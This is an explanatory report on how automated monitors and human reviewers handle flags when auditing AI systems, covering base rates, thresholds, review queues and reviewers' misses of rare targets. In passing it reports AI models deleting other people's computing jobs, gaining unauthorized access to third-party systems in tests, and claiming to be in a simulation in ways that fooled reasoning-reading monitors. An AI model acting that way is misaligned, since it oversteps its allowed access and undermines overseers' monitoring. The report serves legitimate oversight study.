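# Human Review Workload and False Alarms in Auditing AI Systems at Scale

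## What a false alarm is and what happens to a flagged case

An audit of a deployed AI system starts with its logs, which record what users asked, what the system answered and what it did on their behalf. A large deployment produces far more records than people can read, so automated checks first flag a small fraction for experts to review. Hospitals and banks call a flag an "alarm" or "alert". A flag is a false alarm if reviewers find that the record doesn't show the problem they were looking for. When the problem is rare, most flags are false alarms. Human review workload is the work that qualified people do to read, judge and write up the flagged cases.

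Other fields faced this situation decades before AI developers did. Hospital bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit, and staff commonly leave that limit at the manufacturer's preset, according to *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*. Hospital counts of false alarms are unusually direct because an observer at the bedside can check each alarm against the patient.

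The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of medical devices suspected of malfunctioning or of causing death or serious injury. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file certain reports. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that a report is not in itself evidence that the device caused the event.

Banks provide two examples of human review. To catch money laundering, they run automated rules over customers' transactions, and investigators review the resulting alerts. Large banks also practise model risk management, which means listing, validating and monitoring the quantitative models they rely on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's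 *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of those regulators, describes the new approach as risk-based. Experts in model risk management review whole models rather than single flags, but they also have to decide how to divide their limited attention.

Logs of AI sessions are the newest setting. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes how developers use separate AI models, called monitors, to read transcripts of what AI agents did inside the company. People then examine whatever the monitors flag. GovAI knew of only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about this.

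### The path of a flagged case

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview how it monitors its own staff's use of its models. The explanation is detailed enough to trace how the monitoring would handle a session in which an AI coding agent, deep into a long task, deletes other people's computing jobs.

First, an automated monitor reads the agent's output after the fact and flags roughly 1% of the internal traffic it covers. Experts don't read individual sessions at this step. They design the monitor and choose its threshold, the score above which it flags a case. The threshold determines how much reviewers at later steps have to read.

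A person or a piece of software then takes a first look at the flagged case. At Anthropic, software also does this step. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of the monitors, and a summarising tool picks out the most concerning of the rest. In banks, people do much of this work. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, describes investigators who discard an alert, refer it to an in-house team that examines the customer, or file a Suspicious Transaction Report with the national financial intelligence unit. Each first look by a person may be brief, but the time adds up over thousands of alerts, and most of it goes to false alarms.

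The session in the example might get no further. The monitor flagged two real incidents of this sort, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs in bulk, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on higher-risk behaviour. In a separate test, staff planted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. Triage, the process of deciding which flags people review, in what order and how deeply, can 
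drop a case that the check had caught.

The remaining cases go to expert review. Researchers at Anthropic read about 50 sessions a week. The figure was still about 50 in the company's next report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. In practice, this is the review capacity, meaning the number of cases the available experts can judge properly in a given time. Each case takes effort because the reviewer has to work out what the agent was trying to do, whether anyone had authorised it, and what damage followed.

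Deciding what to do about a flagged case can take more work than all the reading before it. Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour on an internal chat channel and then weigh how much effort an investigation deserves. Serious cases may deserve a great deal. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, analysed their internal activations, and signed an agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, for an independent investigation initially lasting eight weeks.

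In the last step, feedback, the people who run the check learn how cases turned out, partly through appeals. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. These figures are useful evidence of wrongful bans among people who appealed, but they provide little information about the millions who did not and none about violators whom no check flagged.

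To find problems that the check missed, experts have to read a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Anthropic did some of this for the automated graders and monitors it used in training and testing Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them chosen by random sampling, text search or other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They report few important misses. Because no flag prompts this reading, reviewers can easily skip it when the queue of flagged cases is long.

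### One table, two error rates

Suppose a deployment logs one million sessions, and 100 of them contain the problem the check is meant to detect. The check flags 90 of those 100 and 1% of the rest.

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Five quantities come straight out of the table:

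- The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that get flagged: 90 in 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of problem-free cases that get flagged: 9,999 in 999,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real problems: 90 in 10,089, or about 0.9%. Medicine calls this the positive predictive value.
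- The false-alarm share is one minus precision: 9,999 in 10,089, or about 99.1%.

The same check can have a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-alarm share of 99%. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of problem-free sessions, almost none of which anyone will review. The false-alarm share is the number of false alarms divided by the number of flags, which make up the reviewer's workload. An engineer who quotes 1% and a reviewer who complains of 99% can both be right, and the gap between their figures widens as the problem gets rarer.

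Banks usually call the false-alarm share their "false positive rate". For example, DataRobot's *Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Alert Scoring*, a software vendor's documentation, gives a "False Positive Rate" of 90% because 1,436 of the 1,600 alerts in its example led to no filed report. But all 1,600 records were already alerts, and nobody can calculate the false-positive rate in the statistical sense without a count of the transactions that the rules let through. Swift's figures for banks, "False Positive" rates of roughly 70–95%, also refer to alerts. It would be a mistake to compare them with an AI monitor's 1% and conclude that the monitor is seventy or more times better, because the bank's rules may well flag under 1% of legitimate payments.

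Anthropic's search for further break-ins is a real example of this. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. If only incidents that severe count as real, far more than 99.9% of the flags were false alarms, even though the scan flagged only 1.9% of the transcripts.

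### Flags that come to nothing for other reasons

A flag can lead to no action without being a false alarm, a distinction that hospital researchers have worked out carefully. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review, adopts a scheme from Schmid and colleagues that sorts alarms into three classes: technically false, technically correct but calling for no action, and both correct and clinically relevant. A slipped sensor causes a technically false alarm, while a heart rate that crosses its limit for only two seconds causes a correct alarm that calls for no action.

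The share of alarms reported as false depends heavily on how alarms are classified. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites an observational study that recorded 2,942 alarms over 298 monitored hours, of which 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and significant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a count by Lawless of 2,176 alarms in a paediatric unit, of which 68% were false, 26% were set off by staff handling the patient, and 5% were significant. The lower paediatric figure doesn't show that those monitors were more accurate, because some researchers also count alarms from staff handling as false, which would raise it to about 94%. The often-quoted figure of "up to 99%" for hospital alarms, which appears in *Staff perspectives*, combines false and non-actionable alarms.

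Better sensors or a better check reduce false alarms, while a narrower definition of what to flag reduces flags that are correct but unimportant. AI monitoring produces many flags of the second kind. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of these were correct but left nothing to fix, because they came from staff who were attacking the system on purpose to test it.

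A flag can also duplicate an earlier one. A US hospital must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must then report it to the FDA too, so the FDA can receive two reports of one death. A single report can also cover several events, and the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists a field for the number of events a report summarises. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, because four runs of one test all attacked the same target. A duplicate is a true flag, so counting it as false understates the check's precision. Counting it as a new problem overstates how common the problem is.

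Some cases close because nobody can determine whether the flag was correct. The FDA notes that cause is especially hard to establish when no one has verified the circumstances or examined the device. Ai.rud.is describes a similar case from Anthropic's August report, in which an AI agent outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs. The site says Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Such cases belong in neither column of the table. If reviewers count them as false alarms, the check will look less accurate than it is, and whoever next adjusts the threshold will have a reason to suppress flags that may have been correct.

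### False by whose standard

In real operations nobody knows which sessions contain the problem, though the table above is built as if someone did. Instead, someone applies a reference standard, a procedure whose verdict counts as the truth. The false-alarm share can change a good deal depending on the standard.

Two alarm studies use very different standards for judging alarms. In *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems*, an experienced physician judged every alarm afterwards from data plots and video. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* calls an alarm actionable if staff intervene against a patient's deterioration within a certain time; merely assessing the patient does not count. If a nurse checks a patient with falling oxygen levels and decides to wait, the physician might call the alarm true, but it would be non-actionable under the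 intervention rule. A worse weakness of the intervention rule is that an alarm everyone wrongly ignored would be recorded as one that needed no action. Staff worn down by constant alarms respond to fewer of them (alert fatigue), and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* acknowledges that alarms needing immediate intervention can go unnoticed for this reason.

Banks usually count an alert as correct if the investigator filed a report. But a report records a suspicion and does not establish that anyone laundered money. Swift says that 2–10% of alerts become reports, and that less than 10% of reports are of immediate use to law enforcement. Precision is therefore up to 10% if every filed report counts as a real problem, and under 1% if only immediately useful reports count. A bank could also raise its measured precision just by filing more reports.

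Verdicts on AI sessions are no more stable. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. After a longer analysis of the same transcripts, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their conduct reckless, and that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' stated beliefs. An AI reviewer can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that new monitors which read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned it most, because they accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. If such a monitor's verdict were the standard, a flag on that session would have counted as a false alarm.

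### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from given rates, such as how many flags a check will raise at a given threshold, but someone still has to measure the rates. Experiments come closest to avoiding the problem of the standard, because an experimenter who plants the targets knows where they are. They can also isolate causes, but their material is artificial and their participants often don't do the job for a living.

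Official auditors can read files that outsiders never see, so they can count what an agency left unread and measure how long it sat, but each audit covers only one queue over one period. Supervisory guidance describes what regulators expect of banks, and surveys record what banks say they do, but neither can show that these practices catch more errors.

Operating data show real volumes and outcomes, but mostly for flagged cases, so they can be used to estimate precision but rarely sensitivity. The FDA's device reports can't be used even to estimate rates of harm, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often each device is used. The agency warns readers against using the reports this way. Enforcement cases contain the most detailed accounts of how a review process failed, but they cover only firms that regulators caught, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures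 are.

Almost all information about AI monitoring comes from developers' own reports, and the developers choose what to include. GovAI objects that Anthropic does not publish how often synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions, get through the later filters to a human reader. Anthropic publishes only how often its monitors flag them. The test with five planted transcripts partly addresses this objection, but the sample is very small. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

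## Theory: rare problems, alarm thresholds and review queues

### Precision from three numbers

If the million sessions in the earlier table are one day's traffic, reviewers receive 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones that day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 1,680 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 210 people.

The same counting works for any check. Write b for the base rate (0.01% in the table), s for the sensitivity (90%) and f for the false-positive rate (1%). True flags make up a share b × s of all sessions, and false flags make up a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

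precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In the example this is 0.00009 / 0.010089, which gives the table's 0.9%. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, and it is often easier to use as odds:

true flags / false flags = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The first factor is the odds that a session picked at random is bad, here 1 to 9,999. The second is how much a flag multiplies those odds, here by 90. Even then, the odds that a flagged session is bad are only about 1 to 111.

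Raising the check's sensitivity hardly improves precision. Catching all 100 bad sessions would raise precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 1.8%. For half the flags to be real, the check could raise only 90 false flags among 999,900 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. That is over a hundred times lower than the original 1%.

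The workload also depends very little on how many sessions are bad. If only 10 sessions a day were bad, reviewers would still face about 10,000 flags, of which 9 would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument early on for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is was already familiar. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel's work on it from 1980. Axelsson's contribution was to work out its consequences for alarm systems. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector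 that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms would be real.

Axelsson's site had one security officer, who probably had other duties. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One person might be able to investigate 100 alarms, but Axelsson expected that nobody would still care about them. Low precision can therefore make a review process fail even when reviewers have time to read every alarm. He acknowledged in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), that his evidence for this was thin. Nobody had run experiments on operators of intrusion detectors, so he relied on research about people who run power stations, mills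 and ships.

Axelsson also noted that when problems are rare, a session that passes the check is almost certainly harmless, however poor the check is. In the million-session example, 99.999% of unflagged sessions are harmless. But 99.99% of all sessions are harmless before any check runs, so the first figure is very weak evidence that the check works.

The same arithmetic applies to language models used as checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of models that verify citations, puts GPT-5.1's precision at 4.0% if 2% of citations are bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, yet their precision was below 3%. The ranking of the tools by precision is the same at any base rate, because it depends only on s / f, but whether a tool is usable depends on the base rate. The base rate in turn depends on the unit counted. The share of papers containing a bad citation is much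 higher than the share of citations that are bad, and the share of AI sessions with a harmful action is likewise higher than the share of harmful actions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, therefore scores monitors by their precision at a stated base rate instead of on the test set.

### Two ways to set a threshold

A lower alarm threshold flags more bad sessions but also more harmless ones. Axelsson illustrates this with a detector that labels anything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for security staff. Acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

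Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, offers a rule based on costs. Let p be the probability that a session is bad, given its score. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a review would have prevented, less the cost of that review. Leaving the session alone has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. The rule is to flag whenever the first is larger, which works out as:

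flag if p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a session is worth flagging once the probability that it is harmful exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Under this rule, a queue in which 99% of flags are false may be what an organisation should want.

The alternative is to set the threshold by review capacity, without considering harm. If 50 reviewers can each judge 36 sessions a day, the threshold is set to flag only the day's 1,800 highest-scoring sessions.

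A textbook model makes it possible to compare these rules. Assume that the scores of bad sessions and of harmless sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. A check with 90% sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate then has its two curves about 3.6 standard deviations apart, and moving the threshold gives these results for the million-session day:

| How the threshold is set | Flags a day | Bad sessions found | Precision | Review hours | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that would justify it |
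|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 1,680 | 1,500 |
| A miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 7,390 | 88 | 1.2% | 1,230 | 1,000 |
| Capacity of 1,800 reviews | 1,800 | 75 | 4.2% | 300 | 175 |
| Half of all flags must be real | 72 | 36 | 50% | 12 | 4 |

Real scores rarely follow bell curves this closely, especially at the extremes, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Requiring half the flags to be real problems reduces review time to 12 hours but leaves 64 of the 100 bad sessions unflagged. That threshold makes sense only if the organisation thinks missing a bad session is about four times as bad as wasting ten minutes of a reviewer's time. Few people would say that about a serious problem, but a manager who sets a precision target may be implying it without realising.

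The last column concerns the least suspicious session that still gets flagged, which is the one that matters when someone moves the threshold. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a session is worth flagging only if it has at least a 0.1% chance of being a real problem. With a false-positive rate of 1%, sessions just above the threshold have only about a 0.07% chance, so the threshold is slightly too low, even though the average flagged session has a 0.9% chance.

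The cost rule requires someone to express the harm of a miss in the same units as a reviewer's time. It also requires scores that correspond to real probabilities, and therefore a decent estimate of the base rate. Finally, it assumes that every extra flag costs the same, no matter how many are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024) challenge this last assumption in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Earlier models of how software should pass decisions to people assumed a fixed cost for each case and an immediate human answer. On a real platform, each post sent for review joins a queue and delays the answers on other posts, so the cost of one more flag depends on how busy the reviewers are.

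The capacity rule needs much less information: only scores that rank sessions correctly and the number of sessions reviewers can handle. But it takes the current number of reviewers as given and treats everything below the cutoff as acceptable to ignore. Suppose traffic doubles to two million sessions with 200 bad ones, while the reviewers still read 1,800. In the bell-curve model, misses rise from 25 to about 64. Precision also rises, from 4.2% to about 7.5%, because the reviewers now see only the most suspicious sessions. A manager who tracks precision and the number of completed reviews would think the audit had improved.

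*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a way to review AI output under an explicit cap on reviewers' hours. It proves that when demand for review grows at a steady percentage rate and capacity does not grow, the backlog can stay bounded only if the share of demand reviewed falls towards zero.

Calculating both thresholds is useful because the gap between them shows how much hiring more reviewers would be worth. In the table, an organisation that thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but has capacity for only 1,800 reviews, is acting as if a miss were only as bad as 175. By its own valuation, the next hour of review would prevent harm worth nearly six hours of a reviewer's time. That return shrinks as the threshold falls. Going from 1,800 flags to 7,390 would take over 70 hours of reading for each additional bad session found.

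### Adding a second automated check

Another way to cut the workload is to run a second check on the first one's flags and send people only what both checks flag. Suppose the second check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It keeps about 85 of the 90 true flags. If the two checks make their errors independently, it keeps 2% of the 9,999 false ones, or 200. Reviewers then get about 285 flags a day, of which 30% are real, and reading time falls from 1,680 hours to about 48.

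This result depends almost entirely on the two checks making independent errors. The second check flags 2% of harmless sessions in general, but the only harmless sessions it receives are those the first check wrongly flagged, which are probably harder than average to classify. A chemistry student's question about explosives might trigger both checks for the same reason. If the second check also flags 20% of these harmless sessions, about 2,085 flags remain and only 4% are real. Reviewers would need about 350 hours, more than seven times as many as if the errors were independent.

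The second check's published error rate doesn't rule this out. A check that wrongly flags 20% of the first check's false alarms and 1.8% of all other harmless sessions still has an overall false-positive rate of about 2%, because the first check's false alarms are only 1% of harmless sessions. In principle, a second check with a 2% false-positive rate could wrongly flag all 9,999 of those false alarms again.

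In the odds form of the precision formula, each check multiplies the odds by its own s / f. The first check multiplies them by 90. The second multiplies them by 95 / 2, or 47.5, if errors are independent, but only by 95 / 20, or 4.75, if 20% of false flags pass. The second check's f must therefore be the share of the first check's false flags that pass it. An operator can get a good estimate of this without judging any cases, because almost all the first check's flags are false and the share of all flags that pass is therefore close to f. That share is 2.8% in the independent case, where f is 2%, and 20.7% in the other, where f is 20%.

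*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports an experiment in which untrained people checked pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. At the software's strictest setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches and missed about 20%. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for people to spot. Reviewers' success also differed considerably between algorithms with similar error rates. The 20% miss rate doesn't carry over to AI monitoring, because the second stage here was human and the reviewers checked faces rather than transcripts. But the experiment suggests that a second stage's error rate may change when the first stage is adjusted.

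A second check is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it relies on different information. If the first check reads the transcript, the second might look up whether the user had permission to delete the files. Running a similar model over the same text with a slightly different prompt probably helps much less.

Requiring both checks to flag a session can never recover the 10 bad sessions that the first check missed, and here the second check misses about 5 that the first one caught. If the checks' errors are independent, flagging a session when either check flags it would find 99.5 of the 100 bad sessions on average, but it would also raise nearly 30,000 false flags. Other ways of combining detectors can also reduce precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images are synthetic,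 the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble only 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

### Backlogs and waiting times

Even a well-chosen threshold produces flags that have to wait for someone to read them. Little's law connects the size of the pile to the length of the wait:

average number of flags in the system = average arrival rate × average time each flag spends there

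If 285 flags arrive each day and take an average of a week from arrival to verdict, about 2,000 flags are open at any time. Little's law also lets a manager calculate the average delay from the backlog and the daily volume, without timing individual cases.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short explanation of why the law is true. Every hour that a flag spends in the system adds one flag-hour to a running total. Dividing that total by the number of hours in the period gives the average number of open flags, and dividing it by the number of flags gives the average time per flag. The first average therefore equals the second multiplied by the number of flags per hour, which is the arrival rate. The law holds for any order of review and for arrivals that vary through the day. It also holds for each class of flag separately, so an auditor could use it to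 check the delay for serious flags alone.

Little points out that the law measures what has happened and doesn't forecast, so a manager can't use it to predict how long the wait would be with one more reviewer. The law also treats any flag that leaves the system as finished, so closing a thousand old flags unread will shorten the average delay just as reviewing them would.

Forecasting requires a model of the queue, and the standard one is Erlang C. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) explains how managers use it to decide how many people should answer calls. The model assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, that reviewers take cases in order of arrival, and that no case leaves the queue unhandled.

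Suppose 60 flags arrive every hour and each takes ten minutes on average. This is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep ten reviewers busy. Call this load R, and let N be the number of reviewers. The mean wait before a review begins is:

mean wait = chance of having to wait × average handling time / (N − R)

The chance of having to wait is E / (E + S), where E is (R^N / N!) × N / (N − R), and S is the sum of R^m / m! for every m from 0 to N − 1. The results for this desk are:

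| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance that a flag has to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | – | grows without limit |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 6.8 minutes |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 2.2 minutes |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 1.0 minutes |

Ten reviewers have just enough capacity for the average workload, but they never catch up because idle time in quiet spells can't be saved for busy ones. When a busy spell puts them behind, they have no spare capacity to recover. An eleventh reviewer provides that capacity. A twelfth cuts the wait by two-thirds, while a thirteenth saves only about another minute.

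Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. A long-standing rule sets the number of reviewers at the load, R, plus a multiple of the square root of R. Gans and colleagues trace its use at the Copenhagen Telephone Company to 1913. For a load of 10, 13 reviewers is roughly the load plus one square root. For a load of 100, about 110 reviewers would give a similar chance of waiting, while ten separate teams of 13 would need 130. This favors one shared queue, as long as every reviewer can judge every kind of flag.

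A wait of seven minutes makes no difference if reviewers are reading yesterday's transcripts, though they still need to know whether the backlog is growing. The wait matters much more if an AI agent is paused until a person approves its next action, or if it carries on while the flag waits. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses Erlang C to calculate the expected wait in this case and compares it with how long the action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the framework requires the system to refuse the action by default. SARC also concludes that nobody can sensibly choose what to flag without knowing how many people will be available to respond.

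### Bursts, tiredness and uneven cases

Actual waits will usually be longer than Erlang C predicts because flags often come in bursts, for instance when a software update makes thousands of agents behave oddly in the same way. Suppose 300 extra flags arrive at once, on top of the usual 60 an hour. Eleven reviewers can handle 66 flags an hour, so they would need 50 hours to clear the extra ones. Thirteen reviewers would need about 17 hours.

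Even a small error in the forecast can make waits much longer when reviewers have little slack. Gans and colleagues describe a call centre that plans for its staff to be busy 95% of the time. If calls come in 5% above the forecast, the staff are busy 99.75% of the time and waits increase sharply. At the review desk with 11 people, going from 60 flags an hour to 63 would increase the mean wait from 6.8 minutes to nearly 17.

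Callers who wait too long hang up, which eases the load on a busy call centre. Gans and colleagues recommend a version of the Erlang C model that includes this, since the standard version overestimates the number of staff a call centre needs. Flags stay in the queue until someone deals with them, so an overloaded review desk stabilises only if someone discards some of them or reduces the inflow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that operators plan in advance to slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers once the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain.

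Uneven handling times also lengthen the queue, even if the average stays the same. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. Erlang C assumes that c is 1. Suppose 95% of flags take 5 minutes and the other 5% take 105 minutes because the reviewer has to reconstruct a long agent session. The average is still 10 minutes, but the mean wait with 11 reviewers rises from the Erlang C figure of 6.8 minutes to about 20. If every flag took exactly 10 minutes, the wait would be about half the Erlang C figure.

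A tool that makes the average review faster can still lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models workers who check AI-generated answers instead of doing each task themselves. Most tasks take less time, but an error that a worker misses creates a lot of extra work later. The average time per task falls, but the occasional very long task becomes more common, and under some conditions the mean wait rises. A summarising tool for reviewers could have the same effect if misleading summaries sometimes force them to start again.

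The model also assumes that reviewers never tire. The formula's 13 reviewers are 13 people reading at every moment, so an employer needs more than 13 on the payroll to cover breaks, training, meetings and absence. In one of Gans and colleagues' examples, a call centre that keeps 100 people on the phones has 200 on staff, each taking calls for half the day. Tired reviewers may also make worse decisions, which the formula leaves out because it only covers waiting times. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of when an AI system should pass cases to people, assumes perfect human reviewers and names fatigue as the next thing to add. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes fatigue, and in its simulations sending every risky action to a reviewer who tires can be less safe than sending fewer.

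## Experiments on reviewers and on automated triage

In the million-session example, reviewers receive 90 real problems each day among 9,999 false alarms. The whole process finds 90% of the bad sessions only if reviewers recognise all 90, and experiments suggest that they won't. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. For reviewers, the relevant prevalence is the check's precision, which here is about one real problem in 112 flags.

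### How often people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, and varied how often a tool was present. Wolfe and others repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Searchers in such experiments can usually look for as long as they like, but when targets are rare they decide much sooner that an image contains no target.

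Professionals have more training and more at stake, so they might do better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 specialist radiologists, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each inserted case went to one radiologist, and nobody reported noticing anything odd. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours.

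| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Luggage X-rays (the 2007 repeat) | 20% (in 50%) | 46% (in 2%) |
| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their daily work. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful in that session. A fairer test is hard to imagine, since radiologists would notice at once if half the patients in a real clinic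 had cancer.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the effect in a second profession. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners worked through five sets of images, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. They detected more in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists further replications with road hazards, skin lesions and moving images. None of the tasks on that list involved reading long transcripts, so these experiments don't show whether the effect applies to reviewing AI logs.

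Reviewers who often find problems can still miss a rare kind. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner put several kinds of target into one search, people missed 11% of the kind that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of the kind that appeared in 10%, and 52% of the kind that appeared in 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* found the same pattern in millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about luggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Game players aren't professionals, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, finding many minor violations may not make a reviewer of AI systems more alert to a rare serious one, such as an agent copying its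 own files to an outside server.

### Reluctance or poorer judgement

Searchers might miss rare targets because they become reluctant to call a doubtful case a target, or because they become worse at telling targets from everything else. Signal detection theory can distinguish these two explanations. If searchers are only more reluctant, they have raised their threshold for calling something a target, so false alarms fall as misses rise. If they have become worse at recognising targets, false alarms don't fall enough to account for the extra misses.

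*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Horowitz that attributed the effect to reluctance to flag cases. The mammogram readers fit this explanation only partly. They called 20% of the normal cases abnormal in daily practice and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. On the bell-curve model used above for thresholds, reluctance that cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also interprets these results as a loss of sensitivity. An estimate from 50 cancers is rough, but the cause matters in practice. Telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful can make them less reluctant, though it will also increase false alarms, and it will not improve poorer judgement.

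### What reduces the misses

Most attempted remedies have failed. In 2007 Wolfe and others tried seven, including having two people work together and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned after each answer whether it was right. The bursts also increased false alarms. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes six experiments in which researchers told people where they had or hadn't looked. One showed a benefit, which disappeared when the researchers ran almost the same experiment again.

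Another idea was that people press the "nothing there" key out of habit. Letting them correct their last answer removed the effect in one experiment, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that it made only a marginal difference in later experiments with harder searches. Similarly, making people wait before they answer helps with simple searches but not with difficult ones. Reading an agent's transcript is a difficult search, so a minimum reading time probably won't help much by itself.

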